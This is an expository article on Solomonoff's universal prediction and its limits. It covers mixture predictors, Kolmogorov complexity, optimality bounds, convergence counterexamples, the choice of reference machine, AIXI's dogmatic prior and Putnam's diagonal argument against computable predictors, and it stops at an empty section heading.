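# Universal prediction: the gap between optimality proofs and algorithms that can be run

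## What is a universal predictor?

A universal predictor is a rule for forecasting the next symbol of a sequence that works for a very wide range of sequences. If a computer program generates the data, even one that makes random choices, the forecasts approach that program's probabilities as more data arrive. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence, devised the best-known universal predictor in the early 1960s. It belongs to algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Mathematicians have proved strong guarantees for Solomonoff's predictor, although no program can calculate its forecasts exactly. Programs can approximate them, but the guarantees do not automatically carry over to the approximations.

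### The forecasting task

A predictor is a rule that takes any finite sequence of past bits and gives a probability that the next bit will be a 1. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018), a doctoral thesis on the philosophy of the subject, starts from two simple predictors. The indifferent rule always gives one half, so it never learns. Laplace's rule of succession adds one to the number of 1s seen and divides by the number of bits seen plus two, which gives 3/4 after the bits 11. It learns frequencies but ignores order, so even on a sequence with an obvious pattern, such as 101010..., its forecasts settle near one half.

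The task is broader than it looks. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that questions about tomorrow's weather or the colour of the next raven already have this form, and that one can rewrite classification and curve-fitting problems to fit it. The form does leave some things out. Sterkenburg points out that scientists often want general laws more than forecasts, that data may arrive in one block, and that a passive forecaster cannot choose which data to collect.

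The source, written $\mu$, is the probability measure that generates the observed sequence (some papers call it the environment or the task). For each finite sequence $x$, $\mu(x)$ is the probability that the data begin with $x$. The empty sequence has probability 1, and the probabilities of the two continuations of $x$ add up to the probability of $x$, so $\mu(x0)+\mu(x1)=\mu(x)$. For a fair coin, every sequence of length $t$ has probability $2^{-t}$. A source can also be deterministic, with all the probability on a single infinite sequence. Dividing $\mu(x1)$ by $\mu(x)$ gives the true probability that a 1 comes next after $x$, so anyone who knew the source could use it as a predictor.

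The forecaster does not know the source and can never identify it from the data alone. Sterkenburg's example is the sequence 010011000. The rule "one 0 and one 1, then two of each, then three of each" fits it and makes the next bit a 1. But "one of each, then two, then four" fits equally well and makes the next bit a 0. Any finite sequence has infinitely many continuations that follow some rule, so a predictor has to favour some rules over others before it sees any data.

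### Scoring the forecasts

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that came. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. A forecast of one half gives a loss of 1 bit whichever bit comes. If the predictor gave the bit that came a probability of one quarter, the loss is 2 bits, and if it gave that bit a probability of zero, the loss is infinite. Because the successive probabilities multiply, the total loss on a sequence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence.

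Total loss alone is a poor measure of a predictor, since even someone who knows that a coin is fair incurs one bit of loss at every toss. Theorists therefore use regret, the extra loss compared with a reference predictor, which may be the source itself or any other rule.

A different score compares the forecasts with the true probabilities directly. The cumulative squared error is

$$S=\mathbb{E}_\mu\sum_{t}\bigl(\text{predicted probability of a 1 at step } t-\text{true probability}\bigr)^2,$$

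where $\mathbb{E}_\mu$ is the average over the sequences that the source might generate. Some authors add the squared errors for both symbols, which for bits doubles the figure. If $S$ is finite over an infinite sequence, the errors must shrink towards zero, and large errors can happen only rarely.

### A mixture of three hypotheses

Suppose that a forecaster entertains just three hypotheses: the source always produces 1; it alternates, starting with 1; or it is a fair coin. Each gets a prior weight $w$, the share of belief that it receives before any data, and here all three get 1/3. The mixture predictor, $\xi$, averages the hypotheses:

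$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x).$$

After each bit, the forecaster updates the hypotheses' weights by Bayes's rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the bit, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. The next forecast is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by these new values.

| Bits seen | Always 1 | Alternating | Fair coin | Forecast that a 1 comes next |
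|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| 1 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 9/10 |
| 101 | 0 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 1/18 |
| 1010 | 0 | 16/17 | 1/17 | 33/34 |

The first 0 eliminates "always 1". The fair coin gives each bit a probability of only one half, so its weight relative to "alternating" halves at every step. After four bits, "alternating" holds about 94 per cent of the weight, and the forecast probability that the fifth bit is a 1 is 97 per cent.

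The mixture gave the whole sequence 1010 probability 17/48, a total log loss of about 1.5 bits. The "alternating" hypothesis would have lost nothing, so the mixture's regret against it is about 1.5 bits. The regret against the fair coin, which lost 4 bits, is negative because the mixture lost less. If the source is the alternating one, the cumulative squared error is 0.29 after these four bits and stays below 0.30 however long the sequence runs.

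The mixture gives every sequence at least $w$ times the probability that a hypothesis of weight $w$ gives it. This property is called dominance, and it matters for almost everything later. In the example, a hypothesis of weight 1/3 gives the sequence probability 1, and the mixture gives it 17/48, which is more than 1/3.

The toy predictor fails when the source is not on its list. For the sequence 110110110..., the first three bits rule out every source on the list except the fair coin. The predictor then assigns probability one half to every later bit, for a loss of one bit per step, even though the sequence repeats every three bits. A longer list would handle this case but still miss others, so Solomonoff proposed putting every program on the list.

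### Programs and computability

A Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of mechanical calculation, follows a finite table of instructions as it reads and writes symbols, one at a time, on an unlimited tape. According to the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can do any calculation that a person or device could do by following fixed rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can imitate any other Turing machine when given a coded description of it. One universal machine serves as the reference machine, and a program is a string of bits on its input tape. In the version used for prediction, the machine reads its input in one direction only and cannot change a bit after printing it.

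The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine. A million 1s in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A typical record of a million coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself. The complexity of a source, $K(\mu)$, is the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities. Changing the reference machine changes all these lengths by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other. The constant does not depend on the object, though for a short object it can be larger than the complexity.

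Any program that prints an object shows that the object's complexity is no greater than the program's length. It is harder to show that no shorter program exists. *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 2013, dating from the mid-1980s) points out that however long one has searched for a regularity, ten more minutes might turn one up.

The literature commonly distinguishes three grades of computability for quantities like this one. A number is computable if some program can output it, exactly or to any requested precision, and then stop. It is lower semicomputable if a program can print a rising series of estimates that converges to it, without giving a bound on how far each estimate is from the number. It is limit-computable if a program's estimates converge to it but may move both up and down, so that a later estimate need not be better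 than an earlier one.

### Solomonoff's prior

Feed the reference machine random input, one coin flip for each bit that it reads. Solomonoff's prior probability of a sequence $x$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p}2^{-|p|}.$$

The sum runs over the programs $p$ that make the machine print $x$, possibly with more bits after it, and $|p|$ is the length of $p$. It includes only programs that no longer print all of $x$ once their last bit is gone; without this condition, every extension of a working program would count again. A 12-bit program contributes 1/4096 and a 13-bit program half as much, so sequences with short programs, or with many programs, get high probability. To predict, one takes the ratio

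$$\frac{M(x1)}{M(x)}.$$

This sum includes all three toy hypotheses. A program of $a$ bits that prints alternating bits forever contributes $2^{-a}$ to every sequence that fits the pattern, just as a hypothesis of weight $2^{-a}$ would. The sum also includes the fair coin, although the machine itself does nothing random, because some short program of $c$ bits tells the machine to copy the rest of its input to the output. To print $x$ this way, the machine must read $c$ bits and then $x$ itself, so the contribution is $2^{-c}\times 2^{-|x|}$, which is a weight times the probability of $x$ under a fair coin. Other programs turn the random input into biased coins, or into mixtures of pattern and noise. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) gives the example of a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random. Solomonoff's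 forecasts approach certainty on the even-numbered bits and one half on the odd-numbered bits.

Some programs print a few bits and then calculate forever without printing another. One that prints only 11 adds to $M(11)$ but to neither $M(110)$ nor $M(111)$. The sum $M(110) + M(111)$ can therefore be less than $M(11)$, and a probability assignment with this kind of shortfall is called a semimeasure. Gács and Vitányi recall that the shortfall bothered Solomonoff, who argued at length with other theorists for removing it by rescaling. Solomonoff's *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* uses a rescaled predictor, whose two forecasts for the next bit sum to 1. Most later work keeps the semimeasure because rescaling makes it one grade less computable.

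The prior $M$ is lower semicomputable, which means that an algorithm can approximate $M(x)$ from below. It can run all programs of up to 10 bits for 10 steps, add up the contributions of those that have printed $x$, and repeat with 11 bits and 11 steps, then 12, and so on. The total never falls, but programs that have not yet printed $x$ may still do so, and there is no general way to tell how far the total is below $M(x)$. A forecast is a ratio of two values approximated this way, so its estimates can rise or fall as the two totals grow. Forecasts are only limit-computable, a weaker property than lower semicomputability.

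A second way to arrive at the same predictor, closer to the toy example, is to average all lower semicomputable semimeasures, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents a theorem that the two constructions yield the same family of semimeasures, as one varies the universal machine in the first and the computable weights in the second. The average is not restricted to proper computable measures because no program can list exactly those, whereas a program can list all the machines, including those that stop producing output. A mixture of only the computable measures can still be defined, and *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) proposed one alongside the machine-based prior.

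### Where the formula came from

The idea began at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. According to Gács and Vitányi, John McCarthy suggested there that every mathematical problem has the form "find an input from which this machine computes that output". Solomonoff objected that continuing a sequence did not have this form. McCarthy replied that if a machine printed the start of the sequence and then carried on, its continuation would seem a reasonable extrapolation. The discussion stopped there, but Solomonoff's formula is close to McCarthy's reply, except that it combines the continuations from all such machines and gives each a weight.

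The 1964 paper supplied the central idea that a sequence's prior probability can be determined by the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print it. The paper contained "few rigorous results", according to its abstract, and early versions needed improvised factors to keep the sum over all programs finite. Around 1970 Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow, made the idea precise by defining semicomputable measures and proving that one of them dominates all the others. The proof is in Levin (2010), *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, the translation of a 1971 dissertation. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the predictor's cumulative squared error is finite for every computable source and is bounded by essentially the source's complexity. Kolmogorov had reached the complexity measure independently while studying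 what makes a sequence random, and it carries his name although Solomonoff had it first.

### Two demands

People want a universal predictor to be an algorithm that someone can run, and they want a guarantee that it will eventually learn any computable source, meaning any pattern a program could generate. In a 1963 critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that these two demands conflict. Sterkenburg reads Solomonoff's theory as an attempt to satisfy both. Solomonoff's predictor has the guarantee but cannot be run. Laplace's rule is easy to run, but it never learns the sequence 101010... All the later work is about how far a single predictor can meet both demands.

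## What do the optimality theorems guarantee, and what do they leave out?

The guarantees for Solomonoff's predictor follow from dominance in a few lines of algebra. They bound its regret against any computable predictor on any sequence, and its cumulative squared error when the source is computable. Neither bound grows with sequence length, but both depend on a complexity that nobody can calculate in general, and on a constant that a bad choice of reference machine can make enormous.

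### From dominance to regret

Dominance holds because the mixture $\xi$ is a sum of terms $w_i\,\mu_i(x)$, none of them negative, and so is at least as large as any single term:

$$\xi(x)\ge w_k\,\mu_k(x).$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the probabilities into total log losses and reverses the inequality:

$$-\log_2\xi(x)\le-\log_2\mu_k(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w_k}.$$

The mixture's regret against hypothesis $k$ is therefore at most $\log_2(1/w_k)$ bits. In the example with three hypotheses of weight 1/3, this bound is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. The regret against the alternating hypothesis was about 1.50 bits after the string 1010.

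The derivation takes no average and assumes nothing about where the data come from, so it holds on every sequence, including those that no program could generate. Suppose that a coin's probability of heads is a number that no program can compute. Laplace's rule of succession still learns the frequency of heads. The rule is itself a program, so a mixture over all computable predictors includes it, and the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the rule by at most a constant. Sterkenburg calls this property universal optimality, as opposed to universal reliability, which is convergence to the truth on every computable source. However, on some sequences a rival's forecasts converge to the right answers and the mixture's do not, even though the mixture's total loss stays within the limit.

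For Solomonoff's predictor, the weight of a hypothesis $\nu$ is about $2^{-K(\nu)}$, up to a constant factor. A rival whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long can therefore beat it by at most about 1,000 bits in total. Over a sequence of a million bits, this averages to a thousandth of a bit per step.

### From regret to squared error

Now suppose that the source $\mu$ is one of the hypotheses, with weight $w$, and average the regret over the sequences that $\mu$ might generate. Log loss adds up over the steps, so the average regret splits into one contribution per step. If the true probability of a 1 is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected contribution of that step is

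$$D=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its expected values over all steps sum to at most $\ln(1/w)$.

A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, connects the divergence to the squared error: $D$ is never less than $2(p-q)^2$. With $p=0.5$ and $q=0.4$, for example, $D$ is 0.0204 and $2(p-q)^2$ is 0.02. Applying the inequality at every step gives

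$$S\le\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

The toy predictor's squared error stayed below 0.30, and this bound allows it 0.55. Authors who add the squared errors for both symbols get $\ln(1/w)$ instead. Substituting Solomonoff's weights then gives the usual form of the 1978 theorem, which Rathmanner and Hutter write as

$$S\le K(\mu)\ln 2+\text{constant}.$$

This version holds for both ways of counting the errors. The same argument also bounds other measures of error. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* lists several, including the squared difference in loss between someone who acts on the mixture's forecasts and someone who knows the source.

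For a deterministic source, the bound on log loss also limits the number of mistakes. Suppose the predictor always guesses the bit to which it assigns the higher probability. Whenever the guess is wrong, the predictor gave the actual bit a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit of log loss. The total loss is at most about $K(\mu)$ bits, so the predictor makes at most about $K(\mu)$ mistakes, however long the sequence is.

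Mistakes are harder to bound when the source is random. If the true probability of a 1 is 0.51 and the forecast is 0.49, the squared error is only 0.0004, but the predictor chooses 0 and is wrong 51 per cent of the time instead of 49. A total squared error of 1 allows 2,500 such steps, and so about 50 extra mistakes. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* notes that the 1978 theorem gives no satisfactory limit on the number of mistakes in this kind of comparison, and derives separate bounds on how many more mistakes Solomonoff's predictor makes than one that knows the source.

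### What simplicity contributes

These derivations used program length only at the end, to set the value of $w$. One could list the hypotheses in any order, give them weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and prove the same theorems. Convergence requires only that the true source has positive weight.

Sterkenburg disputes the common claim that Solomonoff's theory proves Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations. The same family of predictors has many mathematical descriptions, and some of them do not link high probability to short programs. Dominance, which makes the predictor reliable, holds under every description. On this view, the preference for simplicity comes from one way of writing the formula and does not explain why the predictor succeeds.

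Some preference for short descriptions is still unavoidable in the long run. The weights cannot sum to more than 1, and there are $2^{1000}$ strings of 1,000 bits, so a universal predictor can favour a few of the hypotheses that need a description of that length but must give most of them tiny weights. Hutter and Muchnik (2006), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, point out that all universal semimeasures have essentially the same dominance weights, about $2^{-K(\nu)}$, up to a constant factor. However, that factor is large enough to hide any preference among the hypotheses that matter for a given data set, so this argument gives little support to Occam's razor in practice.

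### A source of 1,000 bits

If a source has $K(\mu)=1{,}000$ bits and we ignore the additive constant, the expected total squared error is at most $1{,}000\times\ln 2$, or about 693. A step where the forecast is off by 0.1 or more has a squared error of at least 0.01, so the infinite sequence contains, on average, at most about 69,300 such steps.

An average could conceal a few sequences with far more errors, but Hutter and Muchnik show that such sequences are very unlikely. They measure error by the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, and prove that the chance of exceeding the limit falls exponentially with the size of the excess. For the 1,000-bit source, the probability that 71,300 or more steps have a Hellinger distance of at least 0.01 is below 1 in 20,000.

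No universal predictor could do much better on all sources of this size. For example, there are $2^{1000}$ sources that each print a different string of 1,000 bits and then print 0s forever. Any predictor must divide its probability among these strings, so its average log loss over them is at least 1,000 bits. Slow learning of complicated sources is therefore inherent in the problem rather than a defect of Solomonoff's method. For a source whose shortest program is a megabyte (8 million bits) long, the same calculation gives a limit of about 550 million steps with an error of 0.1 or more. A data set could easily be shorter than that, in which case the theorem would not rule out errors that large at every step.

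The bound also sets no time by which the bad steps must end. The 69,300 bad steps could all come at the start, or some could come after a trillion good ones. A source that prints $10^{100}$ 0s and then only 1s has a very short program. By the time the first 1 arrives, the predictor will have been almost certain of 0 for longer than any computer could run. Some short programs switch even later. Among programs of a given length that eventually settle down, the time of the latest switch grows faster than any computable function of the length. So no computable function of $K(\mu)$ gives a time after which the forecasts are safe.

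Solomonoff's predictor allows for such switches. Hutter and Muchnik calculate that after $n$ 0s, it gives a 1 as the next bit a probability of $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor. Since $K(n)$ is at most about $2\log_2 n$, this probability never falls much faster than $1/n^2$. It is higher when $n$ has a short description, as a large power of two does, because a short program can then switch at $n$.

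The same calculation shows that small squared errors are compatible with very large relative errors. In Hutter and Muchnik's example, the source gives the $n$th bit a probability of $\tfrac{1}{2}n^{-3}$ of being a 1, and with probability of about 0.45 it never prints a 1. On that all-0 sequence, Solomonoff's forecast of a 1 shrinks no faster than about $1/n^2$, so it overestimates the true probability by a factor that grows at least in proportion to $n$. The difference between the two probabilities still goes to zero, as the theorem requires, but that is little help in judging whether a disaster has a chance of one in a million or one in a billion.

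Finally, nobody can work out the bound for an unknown source, because $K(\mu)$ is not computable. A known program for the source would give an upper limit, but anyone who had it could predict with it and would not need a universal predictor. The bound can therefore only be stated conditionally. For example, if the source has a description of at most 1,000 bits, the total error is at most about 693.

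The forecaster also cannot tell how much of the allowance is left. Data $x$ changes the true source's weight from $w$ to $w(x)=w\,\mu(x)/\xi(x)$, and the same derivation then applies with the new weight. In the toy example, the alternating hypothesis holds 16/17 of the weight after 1010. If it is the true source, total future log loss is at most $\log_2(17/16)$, or about 0.09 bits. But a forecaster who does not know the true source does not know which hypothesis's weight to use in this calculation. Even a hypothesis with nearly all the weight may be false and fail on later data.

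### Convergence with probability 1, and its exceptions

If the total error is finite, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. They may still fail to converge on some set of sequences, as long as the source has zero probability of producing a sequence in that set. Events with probability zero can still happen. Every particular infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero, yet one of them must occur. So it makes sense to ask which sequences are the exceptions.

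The usual definition of a typical sequence is due to the mathematician Per Martin-Löf. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a source if it passes every statistical test that a program could carry out, such as whether 1s have the right long-run frequency. Levin gave an equivalent definition using Solomonoff's prior: the ratio $M(x)/\mu(x)$ must stay below some constant along the whole sequence. A source produces a Martin-Löf random sequence with probability 1. Since $M$ can be used to define randomness, researchers expected its forecasts to converge on every random sequence, and a standard textbook even contained a proof.

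Hutter and Muchnik reported that the proof was wrong and found a counterexample in which the source is a fair coin. They build a sequence $\alpha$ one bit at a time. The $n$th bit is 0 if $M$ assigns probability at most $2^{-n}$ to the bits so far followed by a 0, and 1 otherwise. $M$ therefore never assigns the first $n$ bits of $\alpha$ a probability above $2^{-n}$, which is their probability under the fair coin, so $\alpha$ is random by Levin's definition.

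Next they construct a hypothesis that spreads the fair coin's probability over the sequences that come before $\alpha$ in dictionary order and gives none to those after it. Wherever the next bit of $\alpha$ is 0, a 1 would produce a sequence later in the order, so the hypothesis gives the 0 probability one. Mixing a large share of this hypothesis with a small share of $M$ gives another universal predictor, because $M$ still has positive weight. At infinitely many places along $\alpha$, the new predictor gives the coming 0 a probability well above one half. The true probability is always one half, so the forecasts do not converge to it.

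This showed that some universal predictors fail on some random sequences, and left open whether others always succeed. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* shows that no proof relying on dominance alone can decide the question. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture*, answered it for mixtures by proving that for every universal mixture, there is a random sequence of fair coin tosses on which its forecasts fail to converge.

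They prove this in two versions. The easier one concerns the forecasts for both possible next bits. The mixture contains a hypothesis that copies $M$ along $\alpha$ but gives no probability to a 1 wherever $\alpha$ has a 0. Its weight never shrinks, because it gives $\alpha$ the same probability as $M$ does. Wherever $\alpha$ has a 0, the mixture's forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1 by at least a fixed amount, so they cannot both approach one half. The harder version concerns only the probability given to the bit that actually occurs. The proof assumes that these forecasts converge and uses this to compress $\alpha$, which is impossible for a random sequence.

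Both papers dealt with the fair coin. Saarinen's master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (2025), extended the results to any computable source that keeps the probability of each next bit at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, such as a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. For every such source, some universal predictor fails on a random sequence, and every universal mixture fails in the easier sense, which takes both forecasts into account. Saarinen leaves open whether the harder version also extends, and what happens with computable sources that can make the next bit almost certain.

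For practical purposes, the existence of $\alpha$ is a far less serious limitation than the lack of a deadline. The sequence is not computable, and its definition refers to the predictor that it defeats. Saarinen compares it to the work of an adversary and suggests that the failures may be harmless in tasks where nobody is trying to fool the predictor. A stronger notion of randomness also excludes these failures. A sequence is 2-random if it passes even the tests that a program could run given the answers to the halting problem, and Lattimore and Hutter cite a proof that every universal predictor converges on those sequences. Hutter and Muchnik built a semimeasure that converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence, but it is not universal, and according to Lattimore and Hutter nobody knows how fast it converges.

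### How much depends on the reference machine

All these bounds measure program length on a particular reference machine. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice can matter. Suppose that a translator of $c$ bits lets machine $U$ simulate machine $V$. Any program for $V$ then becomes a program for $U$ when one puts the translator in front of it, so

$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c\quad\text{and}\quad M_U(x)\ge2^{-c}M_V(x).$$

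Switching machines therefore costs at most $c$ bits of regret on any sequence. Per symbol, that cost shrinks to nothing as the sequence grows.

On a short sequence, the effect can be very large. A translator of 200 bits, about 25 characters of text, can change prior weights by a factor of up to $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$. Sterkenburg stresses that the order of the choices matters. The complexities per symbol converge if one fixes two machines and then lets the sequence grow, but if one picks the machines after fixing the sequence, the difference between the two complexities can be as large as one likes.

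It is easy to build a machine with a strong bias. Take an ordinary universal machine $U$ and let $V$ work as follows. If the first 200 bits of its input are all 0, it simulates $U$ on the rest. Otherwise it waits for the first 1 and copies everything after that to the output. $V$ is universal, because it can do anything that $U$ can do. But with random input it behaves like a fair coin except with probability $2^{-200}$, and its prior is almost exactly

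$$M_V(x)\approx 2^{-|x|}+2^{-200}M_U(x).$$

Suppose this predictor sees the sequence 101010..., which a 20-bit program for $U$ prints. The program's weight under $V$ is $2^{-220}$. The fair coin's weight halves relative to the program's at each step, so the program needs about 220 steps to match it. Until then, the forecasts stay close to one half. Someone with 150 observations would see no learning, although the predictor satisfies every theorem above.

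Any computable forecasting rule could replace the fair coin, and a longer run of 0s would make the bias last longer. For any finite data set and any computable forecasts that give the data positive probability, there is a universal machine whose predictor makes nearly the same forecasts throughout the data set.

The usual reply is that the bias disappears in the limit. On data from a computable source, the predictors for $U$ and $V$ both converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, so they also converge to each other. But the theorems give no time by which the two must agree. The convergence result also applies only to the exact predictors, and computable approximations to them need not converge to each other. Sterkenburg also cites a proof that for any two of Solomonoff's predictors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

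### Priors that an agent never corrects

A passive predictor receives the next bit regardless of its forecast, and hypotheses that fit the data badly lose weight. But an agent's actions partly determine what it observes, so it may not get the data that would correct it.

The best-known universal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It replaces sources with environments, which are programs that take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. AIXI forms a universal mixture over environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers conjectured that AIXI would learn to act optimally in every computable environment, but whether it does turned out to depend on the prior.

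Jan Leike and Hutter supplied a striking counterexample in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which they call the dogmatic prior. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, a rule for selecting actions. It could be "always do nothing". Then define an environment $\nu$ that produces the same observations and rewards as the ordinary mixture $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever does anything else, $\nu$ gives it zero reward forever, a condition that the paper calls hell. The new prior is

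$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Because $\xi$ keeps some weight, $\xi'$ is still universal.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, so the agent starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of $\nu$. While it follows $\pi$, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so the odds stay at 100 to 1. If it deviates, it expects hell with about 99 per cent probability, so the deviation is worth at most about 1 per cent of the maximum reward. If the agent expects more than that from following $\pi$, it follows $\pi$ and never makes the deviation that would show hell to be imaginary.

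This prior is almost harmless if it is used only for forecasting. It gives the ordinary mixture weight $\varepsilon/2$, so its regret against that mixture is at most $\log_2 200$, or less than 8 bits. The machine with the fair-coin bias could add about 200 bits to its predictor's loss, and the predictor still recovered, whereas here a bias of less than 8 bits can control an agent's behaviour permanently. A small regret bound is therefore no evidence that a universal prior is safe to act on.

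Leike and Hutter also show that for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is the one that AIXI would follow under some universal prior. In a doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike examines the claim that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike shows that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class of environments contains all computable ones, so this property does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

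Adding exploration helps. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. Sooner or later it picks an environment without the hell, deviates from $\pi$ and sees the result. Leike proves that the value of this strategy converges to that of the best possible policy. But the agent will sometimes try things that really are disastrous, and in some environments it cannot recover from them. Leike's proof that the average loss of reward per step also goes to zero therefore needs the extra assumption that the environment allows recovery from mistakes.

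### The search for a natural machine

Many of these difficulties would shrink if there were one correct reference machine. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls formally identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem in the field, and probably the hardest.

The smallest universal machine, or the most minimal programming language, is an obvious candidate for the reference machine, but which one is smallest depends on how size is measured. Using the number of internal states, the number of tape symbols or the length of the instruction table can each give a different answer. Comparing the machines by Kolmogorov complexity would require already having a reference machine.

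One could instead accept any machine that has short translators to and from familiar programming languages. This excludes the machine with the fair-coin bias if 200 bits counts as long, but it still allows the dogmatic prior. When $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about 8 extra bits are enough to reach the ordinary machine from the dogmatic one. The translator in the other direction only has to describe the policy and the punishment, which is a short description for "always do nothing".

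The 2009 paper suggests the more modest approach of listing the properties that a good machine should have and showing that some machines have all of them. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no universal mixture converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence, a property that looked like a good candidate for the list. They remark that if some universal mixture had this property, that might have been a reason to prefer it to the others. They leave open whether a universal semimeasure of some other kind has it.

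Sterkenburg doubts that the optimality theorems can ever help us choose a universal machine, since they apply equally to all of them. An argument for one machine has to appeal to something else, such as the kinds of pattern it learns quickly. But choosing a machine on that basis means assuming something about the data, which a universal predictor was supposed to make unnecessary.

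## Why can no computable predictor keep the full guarantee?

Every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequence. A second program can generate such a sequence by running the predictor and always printing the bit it gives the lower probability. This construction fails for Solomonoff's predictor only because no program can calculate its forecasts. Anyone who uses a computable approximation loses the guarantee on some computable sequences, and two people using different approximations may disagree forever.

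### Putnam's argument against Carnap

Carnap wanted a formula for how strongly a set of observations supports a hypothesis, similar to the rules of logic that determine whether premises entail a conclusion. For a sequence of bits, such a formula amounts to a predictor. Putnam set two conditions for this predictor. It should eventually learn every computable sequence, because Putnam thought that our actual methods of reasoning would eventually discover any computable pattern. It should also be computable, since otherwise it would be "of no use to anybody". Sterkenburg, who reconstructs the dispute, gives a simplified proof that no predictor meets both conditions.

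Let $p$ be any computable predictor, and build a sequence $z$ one bit at a time:

$$z_{t+1}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p \text{ gives a 1 probability below } \tfrac12 \text{ after } z_1\dots z_t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

By construction, $p$ never assigns the actual next bit a probability above one half, so its forecasts never converge to the right answers. But the sequence $z$ is computable, because a program can run $p$ and follow the rule above, so $p$ fails to learn a computable sequence. Logicians call this kind of proof a diagonal argument.

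The predictor $p$ loses at least one bit at every step on $z$, while another predictor that runs the same construction predicts $z$ perfectly and loses nothing. After $t$ steps, the regret of $p$ is therefore at least $t$ bits, whereas the regret of Solomonoff's predictor stays below a constant. The cumulative squared error of $p$ is at least $t/4$. If $z$ has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the theorem for Solomonoff's predictor limits its total squared error to about 693, ignoring the additive constant. The error of $p$ exceeds this by step 2,773 and keeps growing.

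A program may be able to compute a forecast only to a stated precision, and then it cannot always tell whether the forecast is exactly one half. The argument still works if the program calculates each forecast to within 0.01 and compares the estimate with one half. The bit it chooses then has a probability of at most 0.51, so $p$ still loses at least 0.97 bits per step.

The construction can also start after any finite string on which $p$ has predicted well. The resulting sequence is still computable, and $p$ fails at every step after that string. So even a long record of good predictions does not guarantee that a computable predictor will avoid this failure. The sequence also need not be much more complex than $p$, because its program can consist of $p$ and a few extra instructions. Shane Legg later used this fact to prove that powerful predictors must be complex.

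### Laplace's rule of succession

The defeating sequence can be simple, as it is for Laplace's rule, which estimates only the frequency of 1s. In the construction, the next bit is 0 whenever the forecast is exactly one half.

| Bits seen | Forecast that a 1 comes next | Bit chosen |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 |

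The sequence is 010101..., which the rule "start with 0 and alternate" predicts perfectly. Laplace's rule loses 103 bits on the first hundred symbols, slightly more than the 100 bits lost by always assigning each symbol probability one half.

Mixing the predictor with the alternating rule, with a weight of one half on each, would let it learn the sequence 010101... that it missed before. But the mixture is also computable, so the construction works on it too. The mixture gives the first bit a 1/4 chance of being 1, so the construction chooses 1. This eliminates the alternating rule and leaves only Laplace's rule. The full sequence is 10010101..., which is 10 followed by the old sequence. Adding a rule for this sequence would create another exception.

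Combining all computable predictors in one mixture does not help either. If a program could list them all, it could calculate their mixture, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. By dominance, the mixture would learn every computable sequence, which the diagonal argument rules out for a computable predictor. So no program can produce such a list, and the mixture is not computable, even though every predictor in it is.

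### Can new hypotheses come from outside?

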